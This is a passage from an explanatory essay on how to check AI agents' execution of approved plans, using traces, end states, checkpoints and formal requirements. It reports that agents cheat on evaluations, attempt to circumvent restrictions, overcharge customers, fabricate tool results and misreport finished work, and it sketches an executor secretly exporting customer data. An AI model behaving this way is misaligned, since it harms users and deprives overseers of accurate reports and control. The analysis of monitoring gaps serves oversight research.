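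Banerjee and colleagues do not sort the mismatches in those counts into harmful ones and mere differences, and readers can't do so from the published categories. A run that fails several checks goes into the first applicable category on a fixed list, which starts with action mismatch. A run that missed a call and also corrupted a record therefore counts as an action mismatch. Only 200 of the 555 tasks test any facts about the final state. For the rest, the grades do not show whether a missing call affected the data.

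One of the benchmark's tasks shows how a mismatch could be harmless. A user asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180, then corrects the amount to $50 when the agent explains that the balance is too low. The task requires two calls to the tool that validates a transfer. Suppose an agent looked up the balance, told the user that $1,000 was too much, and called the validation tool only for the $50. Both accounts would end with the right balances and the user would have the right explanation, but the agent would fail the check on actions.

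### Failures that only the state reveals

The check on actions missed a failure in another run on the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly processed a payment of $15.50, sent the receipt, added 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. The simulated customer then pressed for details that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly told the customer that it had made up its earlier results, and it later ran the whole checkout again.

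The checks on actions, arguments, order and the reply all passed, because the run included every required call in the right order. Only the check on the final state failed, because the account held 310 loyalty points instead of 155. In-order matching would also have passed this run, though exact matching would have failed it.

Unintended extra effects like this one are common. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) analyses 79,853 failed runs by 12 models on business workflows, and 43% of them left behind some change that the task did not call for. A checker that only confirms the required steps can easily overlook such a change. In 67% of the failed runs, the agent finished normally, made at least one call that changes data, and received no error from its last call, so the work would have seemed complete to someone who checked only for those signs. Comparing a run with a plan's steps is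 a much stricter check, so the 67% does not measure how well the action-trace standard would do.

Checking for broken prohibitions would also have missed most of the failures that Banerjee and colleagues observed. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, 91% of runs respected all of them but only 67% met all the requirements. The system with the best record on prohibitions came fourteenth of sixteen overall. An executor can break few prohibitions by doing too little, for example by stopping after the first two steps of the database plan.

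The agent's own account of its work was also unreliable. For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined in this way, grading only the reply to the user overstated success by about 11 percentage points.

### When agents cheat on a test

How evaluators treat rule-breaking can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counts a model as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows.

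| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the affected attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably, and leaving out the affected attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The comparison does support the conclusion that, when a model often breaks the limits of its tasks, a score based on results depends heavily on how evaluators treat those attempts, but it does not establish that cheating made the model look 24 times as capable. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR detecting the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of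 prompts and instructions can affect how often cheating occurs.

Agents also exceed their authorised scope outside such tests, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to circumvent restrictions.

### Closer to an approved plan

A few of these results involve something like an approval. In one airline run in *Beyond Task Completion*, a customer asked the Mistral agent to upgrade a ticket. The agent said the upgrade would cost another $69 and the customer agreed, but the agent charged $209. The final database matched the reference because the task's author had expected an upgrade at its real price.

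The reference described the result the author considered correct, but the customer had approved something else. Conformance therefore has to be judged against what the approver accepted. Zhang and colleagues' system, which compares the approved changes with the recorded ones, would have caught the overcharge if the approved changes had included the amount.

Yu and colleagues rule out that kind of discrepancy by design. In their default set-up, the agent only prepares a draft. The software submits it after the customer has confirmed the important fields, and only if those fields still match what the customer approved. The high failure rate on process checks comes from other requirements, including notices that the customer should have received before confirming. An executor can thus carry out an approved action exactly and still give the approver reason to complain about how it obtained the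 approval. A list of approved steps or promised states would reveal this only if it also covered what the approver had to be told.

Vasudevan and colleagues report the most encouraging result for approved plans. For each case, they gave two models a route that software had already shown to be safe and to reach all the outcomes. The share of runs that reached the outcomes without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. So at most 8.5% and 2.8% of the runs with these routes could have reached the outcomes while breaking a rule. The agents seem to have broken rules mostly while searching for a way to reach the outcomes, and an agent with a good plan has less need to search.

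But the routes were known to work in simulated cases that behave predictably, while the engineer's migration plan hasn't been proven to work. If the backup disk turns out to be full, the executor has to choose its own route again, and the higher rates of rule-breaking may be the better guide.

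## Whether changed steps are a sign of worse execution

An agent can break rules and still reach the right result, but agents that depart from their plans may be more likely to reach the wrong one. If they are, even an approver who cares only about results has reason to watch the steps, because a changed step would be an early sign of trouble. Otherwise, many of the runs flagged by a check on steps will turn out well.

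### Plan compliance and fixed bugs

The largest body of evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. They used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test code, to fix reported bugs in real software projects. Their 21,120 runs cover 497 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Four models attempted every problem under eight versions of the plan. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and, judging by the total, the other seven versions once each.

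The standard plan was the generic workflow described earlier (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), which nobody had approved for any particular bug. The models are also much weaker than the strongest of late 2026, and a stronger model might skip steps for better reasons or hide the damage better.

Liu and colleagues compared the compliance scores of runs that fixed the bug with those of runs that did not. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if compliance and success were unrelated.

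| Model | Did successful runs follow the standard plan more closely? | p-value | Usual departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Yes | 0.00001 | Adds steps outside the plan |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.032 | Skips and reorders phases |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Slightly, but not significantly | 0.60 | Skips and reorders phases |
| GPT-5 mini | No, slightly less closely, but not significantly | 0.285 | Skips reproduction, adds steps |

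A statistically significant difference can still be too small for an engineer to use to guess whether a given run failed. For six of the other plan versions, Liu and colleagues published average compliance scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for successful and failed runs. Except for DeepSeek-R1, the two averages never differ by more than 0.05, and in several cases the failed runs have the higher average. With one version, Devstral-small's successful runs averaged 0.92 and its failed runs 0.91.

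DeepSeek-R1's gaps are much larger, between 0.13 and 0.31, but tool-call errors explain some of them. The model often wrote its tool calls as plain text that the software couldn't execute, and the run ended after repeated errors. This happened on 349 problems when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the plan added a summary at the end. A run that ends early this way contains few of the planned phases and fixes nothing, so its low compliance and its failure have the same cause.

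### Easy and hard bugs

A problem's difficulty can also affect both whether an agent follows its plan and whether it succeeds. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easier problems, where the bug report was likely to contain everything it needed to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Since agents fail more often on hard problems, this pattern alone could make following the plan look harmful.

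An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent faces 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones, and skipping the step of reproducing a bug lowers its chance of success by 10 percentage points on both kinds.

| | Easy bugs fixed | Hard bugs fixed | All bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug first | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Skips reproduction | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

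Over all bugs, the runs that skip the step look 26 points better, because the agent mostly skips it when the bug is easy.

Difficulty can also lower compliance. On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average, and the agents spent much of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching without reaching validation. If hard problems make agents both abandon the plan and fail, departures from the plan will look more harmful than they are. Liu and colleagues report one significance result per model, apparently pooling easy, medium and hard problems, so their tests can't separate these effects.

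### Changing the plan itself

Experiments get around part of this difficulty, because each model attempts the same problems under every version of the plan.

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Remove the whole plan | Fewer for all four models; small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, large for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Leave out reproduction | Clearly fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; fewer for both DeepSeek models, especially R1 |
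| Leave out validation | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run the project's existing tests at the start and end | Slightly fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summarise the changes at the end | Little difference, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproducing | Almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3; moderately fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
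| Repeat the plan every five steps | More for all four models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's broken tool calls account for part of that harm, but the other models also did worse. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell back on routines from their training and reproduced bugs more consistently than they did with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase. The incomplete plan seems to have suppressed those useful routines. By analogy, an engineer who approves a migration plan without a restore test might get a less careful migration than one who lets the executor choose the method.

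DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs when the plan put the patch before reproduction, up from 191 with the standard plan, but the gain was probably due to chance. When Liu and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model had consistently succeeded or consistently failed in three runs with the standard plan, its success rate went from 38.3% to 38%. This is a weak test of whether order matters, because DeepSeek-V3 often skipped reproduction anyway. Devstral-small, which relies on reproduction, mostly kept doing it first despite the new instruction.

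Chance strongly affects these comparisons. Across the three runs with the same standard plan, GPT-5 mini's results varied on 19% of problems and DeepSeek-R1's on 42%, with the other two models in between. The reminders still helped when the comparison was limited to problems with consistent results.

All these experiments change the agent's instructions, which is different from changing how closely it follows them. Reminders, for example, raised success for all four models but raised measured compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that reminders stop an agent from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. The compliance score is based only on phases, so it can miss such drift. The reminders may therefore have helped by keeping the agent on task, without making it take more of the listed steps.

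### Correct fixes that may come from memory

Every model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. The last column below shows how many of these bugs the model had failed to fix in all three runs with the standard plan.

| Model | Fixed only without the plan | After three failures with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 |

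So about two thirds of these apparent gains may be luck. Liu and colleagues read the runs and found a common pattern. With the plan, the agent tried to reproduce the bug, wrote an incorrect test, and then kept changing its patch, trying and failing to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

This could mean that the step was a bad idea for that agent. An executor that couldn't write a working restore test might keep rejecting good backups and never migrate. But Liu and colleagues find the pattern alarming because the model may have seen the fix during training. They cite OpenAI's 2026 explanation of why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the coding ability of the best models. A model that remembers the answer doesn't need to reproduce the bug or validate the patch, so we can infer little from its success about how it would handle a bug it hasn't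 seen.

This is a reason to look at the steps even when the result is right, but the steps are only a clue, because a skilled programmer may also go straight to the fix when a bug report makes the fault obvious. SWE-bench Pro is supposed to overlap less with training data, but it is also harder, and the comparison used only 31 of its problems. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the success came from memory.

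For someone approving a single plan, whether the model remembered the answer matters mostly for predicting how it will do next time, because a correct patch works either way. A company's own database migration has no published answer to remember, so an executor that skipped the restore test would be relying on general experience or luck.

Training can also make compliance misleading. Most of Devstral-small's runs followed the standard order even with no plan. Its successful runs scored 0.99 for order when Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan to it, but only 0.75 when the plan put the patch before reproduction. The higher score is therefore partly due to the standard plan matching the model's habits. An approved plan may well depart from those habits, for instance because the company has an unusual backup arrangement. Good compliance with a familiar workflow is then weak evidence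 that the executor will follow the approved plan.

### Executors with less freedom to depart

A more direct test is to vary how much freedom the executor has. Oota and colleagues did this in September 2026 with three openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were 134 simulated household chores in ALFWorld, 1,341 web tasks in Mind2Web, 204 in WebArena, and the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The team repeated most conditions three times.

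The paper's generic executor, which is free to ignore the plan, kept the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs. The paper's summary gives 22% to 45%, but that range covers only three of the benchmarks and omits the lowest result. The executor kept the order less often when plans were longer. In ALFWorld, it did so for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

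Some decline with plan length is unavoidable when a single missed step fails the whole plan. If an executor had an 85% chance of keeping each step, independently of the others, it would keep every step in 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. The decline in ALFWorld is steeper, perhaps because harder tasks tend to have longer plans.

Oota and colleagues compare success rates between executors, rather than between runs that preserved the plan and runs that did not. One executor, described earlier, works through a fixed plan. Another takes one step at a time and may revise the rest of the plan after seeing the result. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed.

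| Tasks | Model | Generic executor, free to ignore the plan | Fixed plan | Revisable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
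| WebArena | DeepSeek | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

If we include Mind2Web, where success rates were much lower, the fixed plan beat the generic executor in nine of twelve comparisons and tied in one. This is some evidence that an executor does worse when it can drift from its plan unnoticed. But the revisable plan beat the fixed one in seven of the twelve, so deliberate changes in response to results did no consistent harm. Several of the differences are small. The executors also write their own plans and call the model in different ways, so they differ in more than how strictly they keep to the order of steps.

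The paper's headline gains are larger but are weaker evidence about departures. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% with the generic executor to 92% with one that tries several candidate plans (more than three per task on average), each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the most promising run. To separate the value of planning from that of extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran an executor without a plan three times and had the same judge choose among the runs. This reached only 53% on ALFWorld, but on SWE-bench Verified it beat the executor with several plans by 41% to 40%.

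Completing the plan was a poor guide to success. On SWE-bench Verified, Oota and colleagues measured plan completion for two models, once per task. The fixed-plan executor completed all the steps it still needed in 1% of tasks, yet it fixed 37% of the bugs with DeepSeek and 30% with Qwen. By this measure, nearly all of its successes left part of the plan undone. An approver might still object if the unfinished part was a final check. In ALFWorld, the executor with a revisable plan completed every step and still failed 34% to 45% of the tasks, although a plan is easier to complete when the executor can rewrite it.

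Following a plan that looked good also did not reliably lead to success. When a language model rated the plans for the ALFWorld tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was at most 0.18 for every executor.

### How often harmless departures set off an alarm

Researchers who design flexible standards often argue that a checker with a single reference path will mark good runs as failures. Shi and colleagues, for example, write that such matching "inherently penalizes legitimate exploratory strategies". This can happen. If the reference path finds a message by its date, an agent that finds it by the sender's name will not match. However, Shi and colleagues give no false-alarm rate to show how often this happens.

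Their experiments don't include a checker that accepts only one path. They compare stage-by-stage evaluation with scores for whole runs, which on ToolSandbox already come from a graph of milestones that allows several routes. Their main measure is the spread between different models' average scores. A checker that unfairly marked down one model could also widen that spread, so a wider spread doesn't show that the verdicts are more accurate.

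Their system also stops runs that it classifies as beyond recovery. It would have stopped between 17% and 27% of the ToolSandbox runs, depending on the model. Shi and colleagues applied the stopping rule to recordings of complete runs, so they could have counted how many of the runs it would have stopped went on to succeed, but they do not report this.

One of the paper's examples looks like a false alarm. An agent that had to set a reminder first called an unsuitable tool with malformed arguments, then found the right tool after several more attempts. The whole run scored 1.0, but the new system gave one stage 0.272, low enough to trigger a stop. The failed calls wasted time, and a developer may want to know about them. But if they changed nothing, an approver who wanted the reminder set would have little to object to. An evaluation that allows several routes can therefore still raise false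 alarms if it also penalises clumsiness.

The averages published by Liu and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how often a check for all four phases would fail a successful run. With regular reminders of the standard plan, GPT-5 mini's successful runs contained 71% of the phases on average. Every successful run contains at least a quarter of the phases, because fixing a bug requires a patch. For the average to be 71%, more than a third of these runs must have missed at least one phase, so the check would fail them. By the same calculation, it would fail at least about a quarter of successful runs for DeepSeek-V3 and more than half for DeepSeek-R1.

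Some of the missing phases may have mattered, so these figures are not false-alarm rates. An approver could reasonably object to a patch that the agent never validated, even if it later proved correct. The clearest false alarms come from extra steps. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the project's existing tests, which the standard plan didn't mention. Liu and colleagues consider this good practice, but their metric lowers the score for it. The extra test run in run 2 of the database plan is the same kind of departure.

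To measure the true rate, people would have to judge whether an approver would have reason to object to each departure from the plan. They would need careful instructions, because Oota and colleagues' annotators often disagreed on the simpler question of whether a run had preserved its plan.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. Liu and colleagues suggest using low compliance to trigger a reminder or a revision of the plan, and advise against training agents simply to maximise it. An unnecessary reminder only gives the executor a few more lines of text to read, but stopping a database migration halfway because of a harmless extra test could leave the company's service offline.

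## How the description of actions and states decides the verdict

Some false alarms come from how a checker names the executor's actions. In run 2 of the database plan, the executor made the backup with a different snapshot tool. If the checker names actions by tool, in-order matching fails the run because the expected backup call is missing. If it names them by purpose, the trace reads: back up, test the restore, run the tests, migrate, run the tests, drop the old table. All five prescribed steps appear in order and the run passes, although the executor did the same things.

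### Levels of description

The table applies in-order matching to the database plan at four levels of detail. At the most detailed level, the plan requires the restore test to open the file that the backup step just produced. At the least detailed level, the first two steps become a single phase called "prepare". The last column adds a run in which the executor makes a good backup but never tests it.

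| How the trace names actions | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Backup never tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and file | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Tool | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Purpose of the step | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Phase: prepare, migrate, test, clean up | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Coarser names remove the false alarm in run 2, but they also hide the wrong file in run 1 and, at the level of phases, a missing restore test. The engineer can use different levels for different steps. Naming the backup by its purpose and the restore test by its file gives the right verdict on runs 1, 2 and 3. Run 4 still passes, as it does at every level.

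Naming an action by its purpose also requires someone to decide what the purpose was. The executor in run 4 stored a copy of the customer table on another machine, which could fairly be described as a backup. If a labelling program called it a backup, the trace would contain no action outside the plan, and the run's score on Liu and colleagues' compliance metric would rise from 0.94 to 1.00.

Researchers in process mining, who study business processes through their computer logs, also have to choose a level of detail. *INEXA* (2024) describes a log in which four events record broad activities and the next four record small technical operations. An analyst can merge the small events into a larger one before comparing the log with a model, but all later analysis is then tied to that level of detail. *INEXA* therefore favours merging parts of the process model and leaving the events unchanged.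 Someone reviewing an AI's actions against an approved plan can similarly keep the detailed log and apply labels afterwards, so that a second reviewer can try different ones.

### How far people agree on the labels

Liu and colleagues found near-perfect agreement when they checked their labels, which might suggest that this problem is minor. Their program assigns actions to phases by fixed rules, some of which depend on timing. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the agent first edits the application's code and as validation afterwards. Actions that belong to no phase, such as checking installed software, get the label "general".

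To validate the labels, the researchers drew 20 runs for each of four models and took the first action in each of the four phases, 320 actions in all. Two of the researchers labelled these actions without seeing the program's labels. Agreement among the three sets of labels (Fleiss' κ) was 0.99. Since the sample contains roughly equal numbers of actions from each phase, this means the three sets differed on only two to five of the 320 actions.

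The sample was easy, though. It had 320 actions, one for each of four phases in 80 runs, so every sampled run must have contained all four phases, even though the DeepSeek models in particular often skipped some. Liu and colleagues also sampled no later actions within a phase and none that the program had labelled "general". The check therefore supports the labels on orderly runs, but it can't measure how often the program missed an action that belonged to a phase.

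People can also agree on a label that doesn't suit the plan. One version of the plan told agents to patch the bug first and write the reproduction test afterwards. Under the published rules, a new test written after the patch counts as validation, so an agent that obeyed would appear to have skipped reproduction. An agent that reproduced the bug first would have the phases in the wrong order. Either way, at most three of the four phases could count as being in order. Unless Liu and colleagues adjusted the rule for this version, no run could score above 0.75, which is exactly the highest average they report for this plan.

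Actions in software repair are also unusually easy to label. Test files import recognisable testing tools, so a program can tell them from application code. Liu and colleagues suggest extending the method to other fields, with labels from rules or a language model. Their example is a scientific agent that observes, researches, forms a hypothesis, experiments and analyses. But such an agent might open the same data file to observe or to analyse, and the command alone wouldn't show which.

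In loosely structured work, logged events are often low-level actions with no clear link to any activity. *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this gap hinders standard conformance checking. Many database migrations probably mix unambiguous actions, such as "drop table", with ambiguous ones, such as "copy table".

A checker can consider several readings of the same event instead of picking one. *Checking process compliance on the basis of uncertain event-to-activity mappings* (van der Aa, Leopold and Reijers, 2017) proposes a method that considers a range of possible links between events and activities and gives a probability of compliance. Suppose a labelling program gives a 70% chance that the copy in run 4 was a backup and a 30% chance that it was an unauthorised export. If the run conforms only under the first reading, its probability of conforming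 is 70%. A single best label would have hidden the 30% chance of a data leak, which the engineer would want to know about.

### What a record of states leaves out

Some actions leave no mark on the recorded state, however carefully someone describes it. *Beyond Task Completion* divides the state into lasting stores, such as databases, and temporary facts about a session, such as whether the user has logged in. Of the three kinds of action it distinguishes, only writing changes the state:

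Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, Wₜ),

where Eₜ is the state at time t, Wₜ is what the agent writes and T gives the result. Reading and sending messages change what the agent or the user knows, but they leave E as it was.

Suppose the executor, while migrating the customer table, also opens a table of employees' salaries. Reading that table doesn't change it, so comparing the database before and after can't reveal the intrusion. Or suppose the executor tells the engineer that all 10,000 rows have arrived when the tool has returned a count of 9,400 and the rest are still loading. If the rest arrive a minute later, the end state is correct, but the engineer still received a false report and, trusting it, might have let the executor drop the old table too soon.

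Ordinary logs record which tools an agent called and with which arguments, so they would show the opened salary table but probably not the false report. *Beyond Task Completion* therefore proposes a record that also contains the state, the tools' replies and the conversation at every step. A checker can then compare the agent's statements with the data it received.

### What a log of calls leaves out

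A log can also list a call that did not work as intended. Sharma and colleagues warn that tool calls "can fail silently or return stale results", which is why they wanted the airline agent described earlier to confirm its cancellations. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response that reports success but whose content does not answer the request, such as when a service ignores a filter or caps a total.

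Some of these failures break a simple rule that software can test. Adding a condition to a search can't increase the number of matches, so a count that goes up must be wrong. The corresponding rule for a write is that a later read returns what the agent wrote. The paper lists this rule but does not test it, although it matters most for a backup or a migration.

Agents don't reliably notice such faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment with faults planted in agents' tools. In 6% to 26% of the affected runs, depending on the conditions, the agent ended by confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted the faulty data at first contact, before any retry, so the log of such a run may contain no failed attempts that would alert a reader.

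Conversely, an action can take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. Suppose the migration succeeds but the reply is lost. An executor that tries again may migrate twice, and a checker that ignores calls reported as failed will misjudge when the migration happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the intended result already exists before any retry. Here, the executor would look for the new schema first.

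A log could at least mark which events are uncertain. Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2020), in *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data*, study how to check logs with uncertain events. In such a log, the lost reply would appear as "migration: outcome unknown" until someone checked the database.

### Adding the trace to the state

If a state leaves out reads and messages, the obvious remedy is to record them and make the record part of the state. Computer scientists use a precise version of this idea to prove that a detailed description of a system correctly implements a more abstract one. Sometimes the abstract description refers to past events that the detailed one doesn't keep. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) gives the example of a device that alternately displays 0 and 1, while the abstract description refers to a clock that counts upwards without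 limit. A displayed 1 could mean that the clock is at 1, 3 or 5. The paper's remedy is to add a *history variable*, which "merely records past actions" and here would count the changes of digit. Lamport later noted that the technique was already known at the time.

For an executor, let h be the list of actions so far. It starts empty, and each action is added at the end:

h₀ = ⟨ ⟩, hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ followed by aᵢ.

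The extended end state is the pair (sₙ, hₙ), where hₙ is the complete trace. Any requirement that the trace belong to a set R of acceptable traces is therefore also a requirement on the extended end state.

Two short runs show the difference this makes. Both start with only the old table in place (O). One executor backs it up and then migrates, while the other migrates first and then backs it up. As before, B means that a restorable backup exists, and N means that the new schema is live.

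| Run | End state | End state with history |
|---|---|---|
| Back up, then migrate | {O, B, N} | {O, B, N}, ⟨back up, migrate⟩ |
| Migrate, then back up | {O, B, N} | {O, B, N}, ⟨migrate, back up⟩ |

Only the history lets anyone tell the runs apart at the end. The engineer can use it to require that "back up" come before "migrate" in h, so that only the first run passes. The variable can also hold past states instead of actions. In one of their proofs, Abadi and Lamport build a machine whose current state contains the whole sequence of visible states up to that point. With a record like that, a checker could use the end state to check even the intermediate conditions.

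The history variable must not change what the system can do. Abadi and Lamport require, among other things, that every step possible without the variable remain possible with it, and they prove that the system's visible behaviour then stays the same. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) likewise treats such variables as additions to a description that leave the set of behaviours unchanged. A real log can violate this requirement, for example if the migration stops because the log's disk is full. A real log can also be wrong, as in run 1, whereas a history variable is correct by definition.

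Despite this equivalence, we still have to decide which parts of the history should count. "The history is exactly these five tool calls" and "the history contains no transfer of customer data to an outside party" are both requirements on the extended end state. Run 2, which was harmless, fails the first requirement but meets the second. Logic gives no reason to prefer either requirement, so the choice has to depend on what the approver cares about.

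The engineer could also record much less. Let x start at 0 and change permanently to 1 if the executor ever migrates in a state without B. Requiring x = 0 at the end is enough to enforce "no migration without a backup", but x does not record which tool made the backup. The engineer's choice of variable therefore determines which departures from the plan the checker can detect.

### When a violation can be known

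A history that shows a violation at the end may come too late to prevent any harm. How early a checker can detect a violation depends partly on the kind of requirement. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a requirement P as a set of acceptable sequences of states. The sequences are infinite, and a finished run counts as repeating its last state forever. They define two kinds of requirement:

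- *Safety*: whenever a sequence violates P, there is a point in it after which no continuation could satisfy P.
- *Liveness*: every partial run has some continuation that satisfies P.

Informally, a safety requirement forbids something bad, and a liveness requirement demands that something good eventually happen. "A backup exists throughout the migration" is a safety requirement. An executor violates it as soon as it migrates without a backup, and making one afterwards doesn't undo the violation. A ban on sending customer data outside works the same way if the state includes the history. "A test shows at some point that the backup can be restored" is a liveness requirement. An executor that has already migrated without such a test could still run one later, so nobody can say it broke the requirement until the run ends.

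Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement combines a safety part and a liveness part. In one of their examples, which closely matches the engineer's backup condition, one kind of event must continue until another occurs, and the other must eventually occur. For the database, the safety part is that the backup never disappears before the tests pass, and the liveness part is that the tests eventually pass. If they never pass, the engineer can be sure of the failure only once the executor has finished.

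When an executor is slow, it may be hard to tell whether it is waiting for a busy server or has given up. A deadline solves this by turning a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. If the tests must pass by 6 a.m., anyone can see at 6 a.m. whether they have. Tying the requirement to a later step has the same effect. "Test the restore before migrating" is violated as soon as the migration begins without that test, whereas "test the restore at some time" leaves the executor free to delay. This is also why only some of the PDDL operators described earlier give early warning.

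These definitions concern which sequences are acceptable, whether or not the system could actually produce them. Suppose the migration loses rows, no backup exists and the executor drops the old table. The requirement "no rows are missing at the end" can still formally be met, because some conceivable sequence restores the rows, even though the system has no way to recover them in practice. An approver should therefore attach a safety requirement to any step that can't be undone, such as "never drop the old table unless a check has found every row in the new one".

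Software can enforce such a requirement by checking the state when the executor proposes a change. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where many failed runs ended in a wrong state although no tool had reported an error. Fixed checks with read-only access to the database inspected each proposed change and rejected those that broke a rule. With these checks, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The method works only for rules that a program can decide from the state, such as a rule that a backup must exist. It couldn't decide whether the engineer would mind a particular copy.

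A safety violation occurs at a definite moment, but people don't always discover it then. In run 1, the violation occurs when the migration starts with an incomplete backup. People may be able to discover it only by comparing that backup with the old table, which is no longer possible after step 5.

### A checkpoint before the migration

Suppose the system pauses when the executor proposes to migrate, and a checker examines everything up to that point. The old table is still in place and the executor has changed no customer data. The table below shows what four possible checks would find.

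| Check before the migration | Run 1 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor has called the first two tools in the plan | Misses the fault | Detects the fault | No fault yet |
| The restore test opened today's backup | Detects the fault | Detects the fault | No fault yet |
| The backup store contains a file from today | Misses the fault | Detects the fault | No fault yet |
| Today's backup restores and matches the old table | Detects the fault | Detects the fault | No fault yet |

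Run 3 is the easy case, since the executor has taken neither of the first two steps. But a careless check that looked for any file in the backup store would still pass it, because yesterday's copy is there.

In run 1, the second check detects that the restore test opened the wrong file, but only the last check finds the missing rows. The last check also takes the longest and has to allow for changes customers have made since the backup.

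No check at this point can detect the fault in run 4, because the executor copies the customer table only after migrating. Up to the checkpoint, the run is identical to one that follows the plan throughout. A second checkpoint before the old table is dropped would reveal the copy in a log of network requests, but by then an outside party would have the data. At the first checkpoint, the engineer can limit what happens next, for example by cutting off the executor's access to outside services before letting the migration begin.
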